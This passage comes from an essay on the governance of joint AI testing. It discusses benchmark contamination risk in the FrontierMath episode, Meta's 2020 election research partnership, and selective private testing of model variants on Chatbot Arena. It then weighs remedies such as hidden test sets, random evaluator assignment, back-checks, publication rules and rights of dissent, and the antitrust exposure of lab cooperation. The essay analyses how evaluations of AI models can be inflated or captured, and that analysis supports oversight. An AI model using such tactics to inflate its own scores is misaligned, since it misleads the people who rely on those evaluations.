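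Epoch AI explained in January 2025 that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released version of o3 scored only about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version, with a different set-up and selection of problems. The arrangement still did damage, because readers could not tell whether training on the problems had inflated OpenAI's reported score of 25 percent.

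Epoch AI's remedy was to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems. This is sensible, but a hidden set has to be large to detect anything but a serious leak. If a model's true score is 25 percent, its score on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points. If it scored 35 percent on 250 problems that its owner had seen and 25 percent on the 50 with hidden solutions, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

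An enclave could have prevented OpenAI from obtaining the problems during o3's test, but OpenAI already had them because it had commissioned them.

### Who can say no

In 2020 Meta invited academics to work with its researchers on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Meta covered the study's costs, but the academics took no money from the company. The Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) wrote that they did not need Meta's approval to publish their findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credits them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

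Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's rapporteur, or official observer, for three years. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, conducted 41 interviews with people on both sides, and read drafts, emails and governing documents. He concluded in the journal *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others, because it had only "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

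The academics made the final decisions on research design and interpretation, but Meta could veto work on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let them design new features and test whether these would reduce polarisation. They could only switch existing features on or off, for example by showing people posts in chronological order. The academics never held the raw data, but they checked the code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran analyses.

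One team asked for data on who follows whom and was told no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used such data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind of it. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything else.

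An enclave would have solved part of this problem by letting the academics run their own code on the raw data without seeing any individual's records. But researchers can't use an enclave to find out which data exist or to run an experiment that the owner has ruled out.

Whoever launches an enclave can also stop the test. In a double-blind test, the owner can't see the score during the run, so it would have to stop without knowing whether the model was doing badly. But an owner that received the score before the other parties did could claim a technical fault and ask for another attempt. The parties could prevent this by logging every start in advance and having the enclave send the result to all of them at once.

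### Who publishes, and in what order

Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month before it released Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of the site's "battles", or votes between two anonymous models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few companies, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. The site had never announced this policy.

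The favoured companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data from the battles, while 83 models with public weights together got 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems arose gradually, as the organisers made one concession after another to large companies whose models they wanted on the site. They don't allege a conspiracy, but such concessions amount to capture as defined above, and they happened at a project that began with academic sponsors.

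Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere's own models competed on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings. Their involvement also counts in favour of relying on rivals. Cohere's staff noticed that visitors were seeing their model less often than others, asked the organisers why, and learned about the private testing. As a competitor outside the favoured group, Cohere had the motive and the data to expose the practice, while the companies inside the group had little reason to complain.

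A company can also influence the public without hiding any result. Meta's researchers suggested that the election project finish its experiments first, having told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. Wagner noted that this order also had an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse. The first four papers found small effects, and many news outlets cleared Facebook of blame in their headlines. Meta's Nick Clegg then issued a statement that, in Wagner's view, claimed more than the papers showed. *Science* also objected to the statement.

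In a joint test, the same thing could happen if a company published its good scores in March and its bad ones in September, after the model had a million customers.

### Who is not at the table

People who are absent from a joint AI test can't object to a lenient pass mark. Those most likely to be absent include small developers, speakers of languages the test doesn't cover, and people who don't buy the product but would suffer from an accident.

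Sometimes a rule meant to protect independence keeps some researchers out. The academics in Meta's study could work without pay from the company because their universities could fund assistants and even a separate public relations firm. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries could not afford this. The project covered only the United States, and its members already had ties to Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook's data. Wagner said one could argue that Meta had, in effect, already vetted them.

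### What the remedies cost

The Gujarat experiment tested random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depends on the others. If a pool pays auditors well but nobody checks their work, a plant can still bribe them. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to invent the numbers.

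Random assignment stops a company from choosing its own evaluator. If one of five evaluators is lenient, a company that can choose will pick that one every time, while a random draw picks it 20 percent of the time. If four of the five are lenient, the draw barely helps. This is a real concern because few organisations can test a frontier model. A draw may also assign a biology test to an evaluator that knows more about hacking, and companies would have to let every organisation in the pool handle their secrets.

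Pooled payment roughly doubled the price of an audit in Gujarat, from 24,000 to 45,000 rupees, because honest measurement cost more than a made-up report. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford the extra money, but it matters who funds the pool. If the laboratories fund it voluntarily, evaluators no longer depend on any one of them but still depend on the industry, which may want lenient tests. A compulsory levy would be safer, since no laboratory could threaten to stop paying.

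Back-checks require repeating part of the work. If checkers repeat 20 percent of the readings, an auditor who fakes ten has an 89 percent chance that at least one will be repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The engineering colleges in Gujarat were good checkers partly because they were never allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they didn't compete with the auditors for business. In AI, the second evaluator would need to see the secret questions or write its own. If it reuses the questions, it can catch a false score but not a test that was too easy.

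Parties to a joint test can directly address selective reporting, with little effort, by promising to publish the result before anyone knows what it is. The election researchers registered their plans for more than a dozen studies in advance, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Registration made it harder to change a study to suit its findings, but it did not settle the order of publication, so the parties to an AI test should also agree on publication dates.

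Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. The limit alone would not be enough, because the best of three variants that differ only by luck will still score about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 2 for the best of 27. Full publication removes the bias, because readers can see all the scores. Its main drawback is that some companies may refuse to be tested. In tests of dangerous abilities, the parties may also have to publish the score without the answers behind it.

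A right of dissent lets any party publish its disagreement with the official result. In the earlier example of three checkers, ignoring any interests they share, a cheat has a 10.4 percent chance of success if a majority decides what to publish, because corrupting two checkers is enough. A right of dissent lowers that chance to 0.8 percent, because the cheat must corrupt all three. It also leads to more false alarms. If each honest checker has a 5 percent chance of objecting by mistake, 14 percent of sound tests will draw at least one objection. A dissenter should therefore have to give reasons, and someone with access to the secrets should be able to examine them.

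Nobody has tested a right of dissent in a controlled trial, but the election project shows one in use. The academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, the academics objected, and Meta waited. Meta still published the statement afterwards, so the right to object let the academics delay it and disagree publicly, but not block it.

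Giving seats to outsiders addresses the parties' shared interests, which none of the other remedies does well. An outsider helps only if their interests differ from the parties', so a retired executive of one of the laboratories or a campaign group that a laboratory funds would be a poor choice. The groups that a test affects should pick their own representatives, and the pool should pay those representatives so that poorer groups can take part. Each outsider is also another person who could leak secrets, and may not understand the test well enough to notice a problem. Wagner was a well-placed observer with no power over the research, yet much of what the public knows about its limits comes from him. One observer of one project is weak evidence, though, and an observer who stayed for many years could also be captured.

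### When cooperation itself looks like collusion

Competing laboratories that meet to agree on a test also face antitrust risk. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a safety agreement can look like a cartel to outsiders. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter, even when the cooperation would clearly do good.

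On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. As of early December, there were no reports of a ruling.

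The plaintiffs' lawyer objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. The problem is again one of shared interest. The companies may sincerely want more time for safety work and may also profit from a slower and cheaper race, and their public statements are consistent with both.

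The suit is about slowing development, but a joint test could lead to similar restrictions. If laboratories agree only on how to measure a dangerous ability, each can still decide what to do with the result. An agreement not to release any model above a certain score restricts what they sell, and an agreement on release dates restricts it even more directly. A joint test is therefore easiest to defend when it is limited to measurement.

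Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption, and a few days later OpenAI said it was already working on safety measures with its two main rivals (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Some senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

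Officials were sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The European Union's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026) describe the call for an exemption as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

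The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned against letting the authorities weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers. Their professional society had forbidden members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that argument. A court could also reject a laboratory's defense of a restriction if the only defense is that it makes AI safer.

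The sceptics of a broad exemption are probably right, because it would protect a lenient or exclusionary test as well as an honest one. Companies can already take a narrower route by describing a planned project to the Justice Department and asking for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the project. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The agencies could address joint testing in the new version.

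A request for a business review letter would be stronger if any developer could join the test on equal terms, an outside body set the questions, and each laboratory decided alone when to release its models. These conditions would also make a lenient bargain harder to strike. An enclave would help by keeping rivals from learning about each other's unreleased products. But the letter would state only what the Justice Department intends to do, so subscribers could still sue.
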